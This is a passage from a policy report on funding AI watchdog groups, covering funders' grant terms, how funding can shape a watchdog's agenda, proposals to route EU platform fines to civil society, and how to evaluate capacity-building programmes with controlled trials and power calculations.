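| Mellon Foundation on Humanity AI's first grants | $500,000 for nine groups | Not stated | Yes, as well as journalism, education and the arts |
| Humanity AI, open call | $75,000–$1 million | Up to three years | Yes, in education, work and the arts |
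| Longview Philanthropy | $100,000–$2 million a year | 6–18 months | Yes, on extreme concentration of power |
| Future of Life Institute | $100,000–$500,000 expected | Up to three years, one year at a time | Yes, as well as technical research and journalism |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $195,000 on average in the first wave | Not stated | Very little |

All the open calls in the table have closed, the last on 21 October 2026. A group planning for 2027 can use them as a guide to what these funders want, but needs to ask each funder when it will next accept applications.

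### Core and project funding

Project funding pays for a particular piece of work on an agreed budget. Core funding can also cover managers, accounting, training and the weeks between projects. Eight of the 14 Build grantees are eligible for unrestricted funding.

Suppose a group wins a one-year grant to hire a data analyst. Recruitment takes three months. The analyst's contract ends with the grant, so the analyst starts looking for another job three months before then. The group gets about six months of undistracted work, and the budget probably doesn't cover time for teaching colleagues. The next funder wants a new project and won't pay for a second year of the same skill, so the analyst leaves.

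DFRLab (2026), the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, predicts that more EU money on the same short-term terms "will produce more one-off projects". The Global Disinformation Index (2026) likewise blames short grant cycles for groups' failure to build lasting expertise. Organisations like these stand to gain from longer grants, but the analyst's timetable suggests they are right.

A group with core funding for only one year still can't promise anyone a three-year job. The Future of Life Institute accepted three-year projects and requests for general operating support, but it commits money one year at a time and limits overheads to 15%. If that limit is a share of direct costs, a project with $200,000 in direct costs brings in at most $30,000 for rent, accounting and management. Longview Philanthropy says it usually doesn't mind what share of a budget goes on operating expenses, although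 it caps universities' indirect costs at 10%.

Some funders also won't pay for capacity building as a goal in itself. In its call for accountability projects, the European AI & Society Fund would fund organisational capacity building only as part of a wider accountability strategy. A group could, for example, use a grant to train its lawyers for a particular complaint.

Funders have reasons to prefer projects. They can see what they paid for and stop if the work is poor, whereas core funding may keep a weak organisation going for years. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sets a higher standard for core funding because it is harder to assess. A reasonable compromise is to fund one project first and, if it goes well, follow it with three years of core funding. The group should ask for a written commitment to the core funding, since the funder's strategy may change.

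### How money influences a watchdog without an order

Funders influence groups most visibly through their choice of topics. Longview Philanthropy told applicants not to focus on existing inequalities, while the European AI & Society Fund refused to fund work on "hypothetical future risks" of artificial general intelligence. A group worried about police surveillance could honestly apply to both, describing it to Longview as a possible means of holding power permanently and to the Fund as discrimination happening now. The group will then hire people to do the work that gets funded. After a few years it may have nobody who can work on the other question, even though no one told it to drop the subject.

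Groups' existing skills and interests evidently influence what they propose, as well as the funder's priorities. The Fund's call gave antitrust action against powerful companies as an example of work it might support, yet few applicants proposed anything of the kind.

Self-censorship is much harder to detect, because an article that nobody writes leaves no evidence. Grantees are more likely to hold back criticism when they need their grants renewed. The European AI & Society Fund considered proposals from 24 grantees for its latest Build round and ended its support for ten of them. There is no sign that it punished anyone for criticism, but a group that needs the grant to pay its staff has a reason not to criticize the Fund when the odds of renewal are a little better than even. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that receives money from the Fund, says the grant's structure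 protects its independence, but it said this in the Fund's own announcement, where it would be awkward for a grantee to say anything else.

#### The Open Markets team and New America

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who led the Open Markets programme at the American think tank New America, published a statement praising the decision. Google, its parent company's executive chairman Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999. That August, the New York Times reported that Schmidt had complained about the statement to Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, and that Slaughter then told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. Lynn's team of about ten people then formed the independent Open Markets Institute.

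Google denied threatening to withdraw its money. Slaughter denied that Google had asked for the team's removal, and said Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open and co-operative with colleagues. Even if these denials are all true, the case is troubling because Google didn't need to give an order for the think tank's president to consider how criticism might affect funding. The Times also published a 2016 email in which Slaughter, worried about an Open Markets conference on monopolies, told Lynn to think about the danger to other people's funding.

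However, Lynn had criticised monopolies from inside New America for years while Google was a donor, so the money didn't silence the team for most of that time. The pressure came through grants to other programmes. A watchdog team that refuses company money can still be vulnerable if other teams in the same organisation depend on it.

#### Industry money in AI research

Studies of AI research show how common company funding is but offer less evidence of its effects. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer-science professors at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding they could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The paper compares this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Professors who accept such money often reply that it pays for students and computing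 power, and that their contracts leave them free to publish.

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers and found increasingly close ties to technology companies. Only 15% of the papers explained how the work met a need in society, and 1% discussed its possible harm. This is consistent with industry setting the agenda, but the field may have neglected these questions even without industry's influence.

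Medicine has better evidence on how funding affects findings because researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of funding on civil-society groups' findings about AI as carefully, but it would be surprising if there were none.

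The OpenAI Foundation partly addresses this concern by giving unrestricted grants and not requiring recipients to use OpenAI's products. But its board made the final decisions on the first grants, after outside advisers reviewed the applications. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied for the 208 awards, so far more groups have a reason to stay on good terms with the foundation than have received its money.

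#### Funders with a strong view of AI risk

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the funder at the centre of the dispute over placements in Congress. Its call, which closed in January 2026, covered only work relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. The funder told applicants that familiarity with its general perspective would probably improve their chances, but that it expected many strong applicants to hold very different views. The Future of Life Institute warned that proposals dismissive of rapid progress in AI would probably not be compelling.

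That warning is partly sensible, since a project that assumes AI will stop improving would probably waste money. But a reviewer might also reject someone who expects AI to keep improving and doubts that this will lead to a takeover. These foundations have no product to protect, so their conflict of interest is milder than a company's, but a grantee that concludes the risk is small would still be arguing against its own renewal. So would a group funded by the European AI & Society Fund that decides longer-term risks deserve more attention than present harm.

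These funders' statements that they welcome disagreement are hard to check. Any of the funders could provide useful evidence by listing the grantees whose funding it renewed after they published something that contradicted its views.

#### Governments

Public money can have the same effects. Conservative members of the European Parliament accused the European Commission of using the EU's LIFE programme to pay environmental groups to lobby for its policies. In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some of the work plans it had attached to the groups' grant agreements included inappropriate lobbying. The groups replied that they had written the plans themselves and that advocacy is a normal part of their work. The dispute made their funding politically risky, regardless of who was right.

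The EU's next long-term budget could make civil-society groups more dependent on national governments. The Commission wants to combine agricultural, social and regional spending into 27 national plans, and Euronews (2026) reports that civil-society groups fear this would weaken protected funding for non-profits. An organisation investigating how its country's interior ministry uses AI might then have to ask the same government for money.

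### EU money and fines on platforms

In *Closing the expertise gap*, the European AI & Society Fund and Civitates recommend that the EU fund civil society's technical work over the long term and redistribute fees and fines under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* argues that Europe's technology laws will fall short unless civil society monitors the companies and gathers evidence.

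The first fine under the act supports this. When the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, it relied on several packages of evidence from European civil-society organisations, according to Alaphilippe (2026) in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Alaphilippe works for one such organisation, EU DisinfoLab, but bases this claim on the text of the decision.

#### Fees

The largest platforms pay the Commission an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Fees are a steadier income than fines, but the law reserves them for the Commission's own costs. Giving them to watchdogs would mean amending the law, unless the Commission bought monitoring from the groups as part of its supervision, which would make them its contractors. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions charging Meta and TikTok the fee, because the Commission had set out how it calculates the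 fee in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the charges in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

#### Fines

Fines could reach civil society through AgoraEU, a proposed programme for culture, media and citizens' rights that would run from 2028 to 2034. Culture Action Europe's *Digital Fines to Fund Culture* explains how. The EU's current budget law already directs money from competition fines to seven programmes, with a projected total of €11 billion in 2018 prices. The culture programme gets 5.45% of that money, or about €600 million. A similar rule could cover fines under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act.

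The Commission has left this mechanism out of its proposal for the next budget and wants all fines to go into an emergency reserve. Changing that would take a new article in the budget regulation and a matching one in the AgoraEU regulation. The budget regulation needs the agreement of all 27 governments, so any one of them could block the change. Money could arrive in 2029 at the earliest. A fine counts as income only once the company has paid and any appeal is over.

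Culture Action Europe's claim that the plan would cost governments nothing isn't quite right. Fines have normally reduced what governments pay into the EU budget, and money set aside for AgoraEU can't also lower those payments or cover emergencies.

The sums could matter a great deal to small groups. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. With X's fine, the total is €820 million. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for €10.72bn cultural and journalism fund despite budget clash* reports that Members of the European Parliament want 29.5% of AgoraEU to go to the strand that includes civil society. If all €820 million went to AgoraEU and was divided the same way, the strand would gain about €242 million. The strand also has to fund work on elections, equality and the independence of judges, but 1% of that gain would match the €2.4 million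 of new funding that the European AI & Society Fund reported for 2025.

#### Where the proposal stands

Civil Society Europe (2026) asked in June for these fines to be added to AgoraEU. Burnod's *AgoraEU / Parlement européen* (2026) reports that two parliamentary committees voted on 19 November for an AgoraEU budget of €10.72 billion, and that their text has since become the Parliament's negotiating position. The Commission had proposed €8.58 billion, and a proposal in the Council, where the governments negotiate, would cut that to about €6 billion. Alliance4Europe's *AgoraEU 2028-2034* (2026) welcomed the committees' vote but still called for platforms to "pay through DSA and DMA fines", which suggests that the committees' text doesn't provide for this.

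EU leaders failed to agree on the overall budget on 27 November and will try again on 17 and 18 December, according to *EU leaders fail to agree on seven-year budget* (Hürriyet Daily News). *EU's New Budget Will Test Its Commitment to Digital Democracy* (Tech Policy Press) reports that a final deal is expected in summer 2027. For now, watchdogs should not include money from fines in their budgets.

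#### Would the money compromise the watchdogs?

A company facing a fine could argue that the groups supplying evidence stand to profit from its punishment. The EU could weaken that argument by putting money from fines into a general fund and awarding grants for several years, without considering applicants' part in particular cases. It would also need to keep politicians from choosing the grantees. The Brussels Times' *EU agrees stance on culture funding but sidesteps financial questions* reports that the governments want a committee of their own representatives to vote on how AgoraEU is implemented, while the Parliament wants the power to object to its work programmes. Either body could steer money away from subjects that embarrass those in power.

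Income from fines would also be unreliable. Culture Action Europe warns that US pressure could turn fines into a bargaining chip, and wants the money to supplement a guaranteed budget, not replace it. Watchdogs need that guaranteed budget because their income would otherwise fall whenever the Commission backed away from imposing fines, which is when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

### Safeguards to write down before taking the money

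Suppose the group campaigning against facial recognition has an annual income of $1.5 million. It could decide that no funder may provide more than 25%, or $375,000. A new organisation can't meet that limit at once, so it might allow 50% for the first two years and reach 25% by the fifth. It should also keep half a year of its largest grant in reserve, which is $187,500 at the cap. If it lost that grant, it would then have six months to find another funder or reduce its costs without immediate layoffs.

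The cap works only if the group counts linked donors together. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 philanthropists on their grants, besides its main partner, Good Ventures. If five of them fund the same group, all five grants may reflect Coefficient Giving's judgement. Similarly, a group with grants from both Humanity AI and the Ford Foundation depends on Ford through both, because Ford is one of Humanity AI's funders.

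More funders mean more paperwork. If each funder requires 80 hours of applications and reports a year, going from two funders to five adds 240 hours a year, or $14,400 at the $60 an hour used earlier. Funders could reduce this work by accepting one another's forms.

A civil-society group should publish each grant agreement within a month of signing it, including the amount, the dates, the purpose and any limits on topics. A list of donors isn't enough, because readers can't tell from it whether a grant excluded the subject they care about. Groups whose staff could be arrested for taking foreign money will need an exception, and could show the agreements to a trusted outside auditor instead.

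Every contract should state that the funder can't see, change or delay findings before publication. Progress reports can describe the work without revealing the results. If the funder is the subject of an investigation, it should get the same chance to correct factual errors as anyone else, with the same deadline. A duty to publish would also stop a funder from suppressing a non-profit's unwelcome findings. Longview Philanthropy has a similar rule for for-profit grantees, which must release their results free of charge before using them commercially.

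The Open Markets case suggests that in large organisations too, a director responsible for raising money shouldn't have sole power to close a watchdog team. The board should decide, give its reasons in writing and record whether any donor had complained about the team.

Finally, the contract should specify how the funding will end. If a technologist's post costs $120,000 a year, a funder could pay the full cost for two years, 60% in the third and 30% in the fourth. The funder would spend $348,000 in total, and the group would have to find $48,000 in the third year and $84,000 in the fourth. If the funder gives at least 12 months' notice of any change to that schedule, the group can look for new money while the technologist is still there to train a colleague.

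## Measuring whether a programme built capacity

A funder that has paid for a course, a placement or a technologist's salary needs to know whether the group can now do something it couldn't do before, and whether it would have learned to do so without that support. Many evaluations measure neither. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, evaluated a project that trained more than 400 civil-society groups, reported generally positive feedback from participants, and recommended tracking the training's long-term impact more rigorously.

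### A chain of results

Training can influence a decision only if several other things happen first. A funder should check each separately, because poor attendance and unused skills need different remedies.

| Result | Measure | Tempting but weaker measure |
|---|---|---|
| People took part | Share of chosen staff who completed at least 80% of the hours | Number who signed up |
| They learned | Score on an unfamiliar task, from a marker who doesn't know who had the training | How confident they feel |
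| They changed their work | Records requests, complaints and briefings in the past six months that used the skill, with copies | What they plan to do |
| The organisation kept the ability | Whether the group can do a technical task a year after support ends, with whoever then works there | Whether the trained person still remembers it |
| A decision or practice changed | A documented change that an outside reviewer can trace at least partly to the group's work | Every decision the group welcomed |

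Evaluations of AI courses mostly stop at the second result, while evaluations of placements tend to follow the fellow's career and neglect the host organisation.

Fewer groups succeed at each step between joining a programme and changing a decision. Suppose a programme supports 40 groups. The chosen staff complete it in 80% of the groups, learn the skill in 70% of those, and use it at work in 60% of those. Half of the remaining groups still have the ability a year later, and one in five of these changes a decision. The number of groups falls from 40 to 32, 22, 13, 7 and finally 1. The percentages are invented, but they show why a funder can't judge a small programme by counting changed decisions.

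Even a single policy victory is hard to credit to the programme. If a city council drops its facial-recognition contract after a trained group publishes an analysis of errors, the cause may have been the analysis, a budget cut, an election or a wrongful arrest in the news. The group might also have won without the training. Nor does a loss show that the training failed, since a group can do excellent work and lose because the police chief has more allies on the council.

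In *Strengthening civil society*, Berretta, Lane and colleagues (2023) summarise a systematic review of projects in which citizens of poorer countries monitored public services. They rate the review as highly reliable. It found that monitoring may have increased people's participation in community life but did not, on average, improve how service providers responded.

### The Compassion Capital Fund trial

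The best-designed study of capacity building for non-profits examined the Compassion Capital Fund, an American government programme unrelated to AI. It was set up in 2002 for religious and other community groups that provided social services. The Administration for Children and Families' *Building Non-Profit Capacity* (2010) explains that funders often let such groups spend grants only on direct services, which leaves little for the organisation itself. The fund paid larger intermediary organisations to give small ones training, individual advice and grants.

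*Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of the programme. Ten intermediaries recruited 454 eligible non-profits, of which 237 were randomly assigned to get help at once. The other 217 had to wait 15 months for individual advice or a grant, though they could attend workshops open to everyone. All the groups completed a survey before the assignment and another 15 months later.

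Some of the waiting groups found help elsewhere, so the comparison was between more help and less. Of the groups chosen for help, 72% received individual advice and 78% received a grant, which averaged $10,712. Of the groups that had to wait, 29% received advice from some source and 9% received money from an intermediary. This overlap probably makes the programme look slightly less effective than it was.

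The groups that received help improved more in all five areas the researchers measured. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely groups differ. An effect of 0.2 would move a group from the middle to ahead of about 58% of groups.

| Area | Average effect | Outcomes with a statistically significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Programme development | 0.23 | 2 of 17 |
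| Leadership development | 0.21 | 2 of 5 |
| Community engagement | 0.17 | 4 of 25 |
| Organisational development | 0.15 | 8 of 37 |
| Revenue development | 0.14 | 14 of 36 |

Programme development has the largest average effect but hardly any significant outcomes, because the averages also include questions about a group's progress towards a goal, such as whether it had made plans to serve more clients. The groups that received help made more plans, but the trial found no significant difference in whether their number of clients rose.

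Among the groups the programme helped, the share with a written strategic plan rose from 43% to 64%. It also rose in the comparison group, which was still waiting for help, from 45% to 53%. After adjusting for other differences between the two, Minzner and colleagues estimated that the programme raised the share by 11 percentage points. Without the comparison group, an evaluator would have credited the programme with the full 21-point rise.

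Some of the largest effects are less impressive than they look, because they mostly confirm that the help arrived. Seven of the ten outcomes that improved most measure things the programme itself supplied or paid for. Five count attendance at training, which the intermediaries ran. Another records whether the group had assessed its own strengths and needs, and the intermediaries assessed groups' needs as their first service. The seventh records whether the group had enough computers, which groups often bought with grants from the intermediaries.

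The funding results are more informative, but mixed. Among groups that had never received federal funding, 19% of the helped groups had obtained some by the end, compared with 8% of the waiting groups. But the trial found no significant difference in the number of approved grants, and the waiting groups received significantly more from state and local government.

All of these results come from the groups' own answers to questions that nobody had validated. A group that has just received $10,000 and months of advice may feel obliged to report progress, even though the researchers promised not to show its answers to the intermediary. The response rates are also a concern, because 87% of the helped groups completed the full survey but only 63% of the waiting groups did. The researchers gave more weight to the waiting groups that replied, which corrects for how many were missing but not for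 how they differed from those that replied. The trial understates the programme's effect if the missing waiting groups were the struggling ones, and overstates it if they were the busiest and most successful.

The trial is good evidence that training, advice and a small grant lead small charities to plan, train and look for money more than they otherwise would, for at least 15 months. It did not measure whether the charities served people better.

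### The BUILD evaluation

The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme was far more generous. From 2016 it gave social-justice organisations five years of flexible funding, plus support for strengthening themselves in ways they chose. Ford hired the consultancy NIRAS to evaluate it twice. The first study, *BUILD Developmental Evaluation*, was commissioned in 2018 and covered up to 300 organisations. The second followed 289 of them to look for longer-term change.

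The second study, *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 110 grantees, interviewed 27 and held four focus groups. It checked the answers against grantees' reports and accounts and outside sources such as the media and Human Rights Watch. 83% of grantees credited BUILD "to a large extent" with helping them achieve their mission, and 94% said that a clearer strategy had been instrumental. Grantees reported spending on things that project grants rarely cover, including governance, staff and security.

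The evaluation had no control group. The 289 organisations had annual budgets from $200,000 to almost $240 million and worked on different problems in different countries, so finding similar groups without a grant would have been difficult. The evaluators also couldn't separate BUILD's effect from that of other funders' flexible grants, because they had no systematic information about those grants. Checking one source against another, which Philea (2023) describes as part of the first evaluation too, can catch a false claim about what happened but can't show what would have happened without the money.

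Grantees had reasons to answer favourably, since Ford had paid for the evaluation and some were waiting to hear about a second grant. Grantees that had already received a second grant were more likely than those still waiting to say that BUILD had helped them have an impact. The second grant may have increased their impact, but Ford may also have renewed the groups that were already doing best.

The evaluation is more convincing about what happens when funding ends, because grantees had less reason to flatter Ford on that subject. Groups without a second BUILD grant reported difficulty sustaining the improvements they had made with the first. Groups in poorer regions, where other flexible funding is scarce, faced the most uncertainty. Organisational capacity evidently needs upkeep, and a funder that measures it only on the last day of a grant will overestimate how much of it lasts.

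Ford has since ended BUILD, partly to give its incoming president a clean slate, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation’s BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn’t*. More than 80% of the foundation's grants are now flexible and multiyear.

### Other controlled studies

Some trials have found little or no benefit. In *An intervention to improve program implementation*, Acosta, Chinman and colleagues (2013) randomly chose six of 12 community coalitions in Maine to receive two years of help with their youth programmes. The help consisted of a manual, a day's training and visits from an adviser every two weeks. At the end, members of the two sets of coalitions did not differ significantly in their ability to plan, run and evaluate a programme.

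The paper nevertheless concludes that the method improved capacity, because people who used it more improved more. This is much weaker evidence than the randomised result. Coalitions were randomly assigned to get help, but their members chose how much of it to use, and keen members would probably have improved anyway.

Two other details may explain why the help appeared to have so little effect. In the second year, use of the method varied widely among the coalitions that received help, from 24% to 85% of members, compared with 17% to 32% in those that didn't. Turnover was also high. Only 41% of the people who answered one of the earlier surveys also answered the last one, so members who left may have taken much of what they learned with them.

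The same method, *Getting To Outcomes*, did better elsewhere. Staff are expected to do the planning and evaluation themselves with support from an adviser, according to *Can implementation support help community-based settings better deliver evidence-based sexual health promotion*. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* summarises an earlier trial in Boys and Girls Clubs, where clubs with this support ran a teenage-pregnancy programme more faithfully and with better results for young people. Those clubs all delivered one programme that researchers had already tested, whereas the Maine coalitions ran up to five each, most of them home-made. It may be easier to teach an organisation to do one well-defined task than to improve its work overall.

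*Dissemination of evidence-based cancer control interventions among Catholic faith-based organizations* (Allen, Torres and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of two levels of support for 31 Catholic parishes in Massachusetts. All the parishes received a manual and a kit of materials for encouraging cancer screening. Eleven also had one consultation of up to an hour, while the other 20 could draw on three months of advice, workshops and introductions to health services. Only one parish had run any cancer programme the year before, but every parish became more active. The only significant difference between the groups was that 90% of the parishes with more support used leaflets, posters and similar materials, compared with 64% of the others.

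The trial included so few parishes that it could easily have missed a worthwhile difference. Every parish also received something, so the trial can't prove that the kit caused the increase. Still, a funder planning an expensive programme should ask whether a good template and an hour's advice would achieve most of the same result.

Grants alone may also help. Faulk and Stewart analysed 15 years of data on 400 organisations that had applied to the Meyer Foundation in Washington, according to American University's *Research Partnership Shows Impact of Capacity-Building Grants*. Capacity-building grants led to long-term financial growth, and those aimed at finances did no better than others, according to North Carolina State University's *For Nonprofits, Even Non-Finance ‘Capacity Grants’ Stimulate Financial Growth*. The Meyer Foundation points out that the researchers used independent measures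 instead of grantees' own reports. That is an advantage over the Compassion Capital Fund trial, but the foundation chose whom to fund and may have picked groups that were about to grow. A grant may also reassure other donors, so an organisation's income could rise without any change in its skills.

The wider literature contains little about organisations. Berretta and colleagues found 128 studies of efforts to strengthen civil society in low- and middle-income countries, but most concern work with citizens, such as voter education. They found few or no studies of help with organisational management, training in digital security, or support for groups' own research, which make up much of what an AI programme would offer.

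### Do the results apply to AI?

The Compassion Capital Fund trial has the best design, but its typical participant ran services for young people and didn't have to oppose anyone. BUILD's grantees are more like AI watchdogs, since they include groups that governments attack, but we can't tell from that evaluation how much difference BUILD made. A funder can't use either study to predict how large an effect an AI programme would have.

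The effect could be larger than in the Compassion Capital Fund trial, where most of the charities already had a board and a written mission statement and so had limited room to improve. A civil-liberties group with nobody who can question an accuracy figure may gain a lot from a few days' teaching.

Capacity for AI governance may fade sooner than other kinds of capacity, because knowledge of AI goes out of date faster than a strategic plan does. A programme should therefore put more of its time into skills that last. The evaluator has to set new tasks for each evaluation, because a test written for last year's models would measure knowledge people no longer need.

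Advances in AI tools make a comparison group even more important. If models get better at reading documents and writing code, groups without training will improve too. An evaluator who only compares the trained groups before and after the programme would then credit it with gains that came from better models.

The better a programme teaches someone to audit models, the more likely a technology company is to hire that person away for higher pay. Teaching a youth worker to write funding applications carries less of this risk, because the skill is unlikely to double their salary. The fourth measure in the chain therefore tests whoever works at the organisation a year later.

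Finally, companies and ministries can respond to an audit by hiring experts to dispute it, withholding data or lobbying the officials who would act on it. The digital industry declares spending of €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. A civil-society group's greater skill may therefore change fewer decisions than it would if the group had no opponent. This doesn't prove that the training failed, but a funder should ask whether lawyers or organisers would have been a better use of the money.

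### How many groups a trial needs

A trial compares two averages, and chance affects both. If the programme works only moderately well, a small trial can't distinguish its effect from chance. Researchers work out how many groups they need from three numbers they set in advance.

The first is the smallest effect worth detecting. If groups' scores on a test marked out of 100 have a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations is 4.5 points. The second is the significance level, usually 5%, at which a programme with no effect would produce a "significant" result one time in 20. The third is power, the chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size if it exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

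For two groups of equal size, the number of organisations needed in each is approximately

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *d* = 0.3, the answer is about 175 in each group, or 350 organisations in all. If a fifth of them are likely to drop out, the trial has to start with nearly 440.

Few AI funders support that many. Turning the formula round shows what a smaller trial can do:

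| Organisations in each group | Smallest effect it can reliably detect | Points on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 175 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 60 | 0.51 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 13.3 |

A trial with 30 participants in each group would detect a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in five. The result would be statistically significant only if chance raised the measured effect above about 0.5, so a significant published figure would be at least two thirds too high.

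*Peer Learning and Productivity Across NGOs* (Rao and Thiemel, 2024) reports a trial that randomly offered 21 of 42 non-profits a place in monthly online meetings where they could learn from one another. At the start, the non-profits had each worked with an average of 0.77 other organisations in the previous six months. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size could reliably detect only an increase of at least 0.94, which would more than double the average.

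Surveying more people in each organisation helps an evaluation much less than adding organisations, because colleagues share managers, training and problems. The Maine trial surveyed 591 people but randomly assigned only 12 coalitions.

A trial needs fewer organisations if they take similar tests before and after the programme, because the evaluator can adjust for their starting level. When the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the trial needs about half as many organisations, 89 in each group instead of 175. Averaging several measures of the same ability also reduces random error. The smallest effect that the Compassion Capital Fund trial could reliably detect on a single question was about 0.3, but it detected average effects of half that size by combining dozens of questions.

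### What a small fund can do instead

#### Staggered starts

A fund that can't train everyone at once can draw lots to decide who goes first, as the British government did with its course for civil servants. The groups trained later are the comparison, so the design works only if they receive no similar help while they wait. They may also put off hiring or training because they expect support soon, which would make the programme look more effective than it is.

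#### Near-miss applicants

When a fund has to choose by merit, it can compare the last groups it accepted with the first it turned down, much as researchers did with runners-up for the Rappaport fellowship. If the fund scores applications out of 100 and accepts those with 70 or more, groups with 68 and 72 are probably very similar. The fund should leave out groups with 40 and 95 because they differ too much. It should also compare how much each group's capacity changed, not just its level at the end, and pay rejected applicants for the time they spend on tests.

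#### Tests of actual skill

A test avoids the main weakness of the Compassion Capital Fund and BUILD studies, which relied on groups' descriptions of themselves. The evaluator could extend the earlier exercise of questioning a supplier's claim by adding a two-page test report and a small data set. Participants should be free to use AI tools, as they would at work. Two people should mark each answer without knowing which group wrote it or whether that group had received support.

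#### Tracing a decision back to its causes

A fund can use process tracing to assess the last result in the chain. This was the most common design among the ten qualitative studies that Berretta and colleagues found. The reviewer lists every plausible cause of a decision, works out what evidence each would have left, and looks for that evidence.

The reviewer can rule out the group's analysis as a reason the council dropped its facial-recognition contract if no councillor saw it before making up their mind. Showing that some had seen it would prove little, since councillors read many things that don't affect them. A council motion that repeats an error rate found only in the group's analysis would be much stronger evidence.

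The reviewer can roughly estimate the chance that the analysis made a difference. Suppose the reviewer initially puts it at 30%, and thinks the figure would appear in the motion 60% of the time if the analysis had made a difference and 6% of the time if it hadn't. Finding the figure there raises the chance to 81%, because 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042, and 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.042) ≈ 0.81. The inputs and the result are judgements, but writing them down lets others dispute them. The reviewer should also interview people with no reason to praise the group, such as the supplier and the councillors who voted to keep the contract.

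All of this takes groups' time, and some critics think the sector already relies too heavily on trials. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review argues that treating randomised trials as the only measure of non-profits' worth can distract managers from their ties to the community and favour larger, more traditional organisations. The danger is real if a funder ranks groups by their scores, but much smaller if it uses the scores only to judge its own programme and never to decide which group gets its next grant.

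### A plan for 40 groups

Suppose a fund has $2 million for a two-year programme, or $50,000 for each of 40 groups. It can sort them into 20 pairs of similar size and skill, then toss a coin to decide which group in each pair starts immediately and which starts a year later. Each group receives 12 months of support. Before the programme starts, the fund should publish a plan that names the skills test score at month 12 as the main result. If it used 20 measures without choosing a main one in advance, at least one would probably look significant by chance.

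| Month | 20 early groups | 20 late groups | What the fund learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the test, then start | Take the test, then wait | Starting level |
| 6 | Report attendance and send examples of work that used the skill | Report any help from elsewhere | Whether people take part and use what they learn |
| 12 | Take a new test as support ends | Take the same new test, then start | The effect of a year's support |
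| 24 | Take a new test without help | Take the same test as support ends | Whether the early groups kept the ability |
| 36 | | Take a new test without help | Whether the late groups kept it |

After month 12, no unsupported groups remain in the programme. The fund should therefore pay 20 applicants who narrowly missed selection to take the tests at the start and at month 24. They are a weaker comparison than the late groups, but their results will show how much everyone has improved because of better AI tools.

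Each group can choose any two people to spend three hours on the test, because it would also choose who handled a real case. The fund should count every group it assigned, including those that drop out, and pay all of them for their time so that the waiting groups have a reason to reply.

At month 0, the fund asks each group which decisions it hopes to influence. At month 30, an outside reviewer traces four of these decisions, drawn at random from those the authorities have since made. The draw is random because groups would choose their successes if they picked the cases themselves.

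The 180 tests would take 1,080 hours of the groups' time. Marking would take another 180 hours, tracing the four decisions 160, and interviews and analysis 200. At the $60 an hour used earlier, the evaluation would cost $97,200, which would add about 5% to the programme's budget.

The fund should agree on what would make it stop or change course before it sees any results:

- At month 6, if fewer than 70% of the chosen staff are keeping up, or fewer than half of the early groups have used the skill in their work, it interviews those groups and changes the format before anyone else starts.
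- At month 12, if the early groups' average gain is less than 3 points above the late groups', it cancels the planned support and gives the late groups the same $50,000 each as core funding. If the difference is between 3 and 8 points, it continues but changes whichever step in the chain lost the most groups. Above 8 points, it continues unchanged.
- At month 24, if fewer than two thirds of the early groups that passed at month 12 can still pass, it stops offering one-year support and puts the money into longer posts.
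- At any time, if the programme exposes confidential files or puts someone in danger, it suspends the activity responsible.

The rule for month 12 will sometimes be wrong. With a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.7 between the first and second tests, the measured difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. A programme with no effect would fall below the 3-point limit about 80% of the time, and one with a true effect of 8 points would do so about 7% of the time. A fund that considers it worse to cancel a good programme than to continue a bad one can lower the limit, as long as it does so before month 12.
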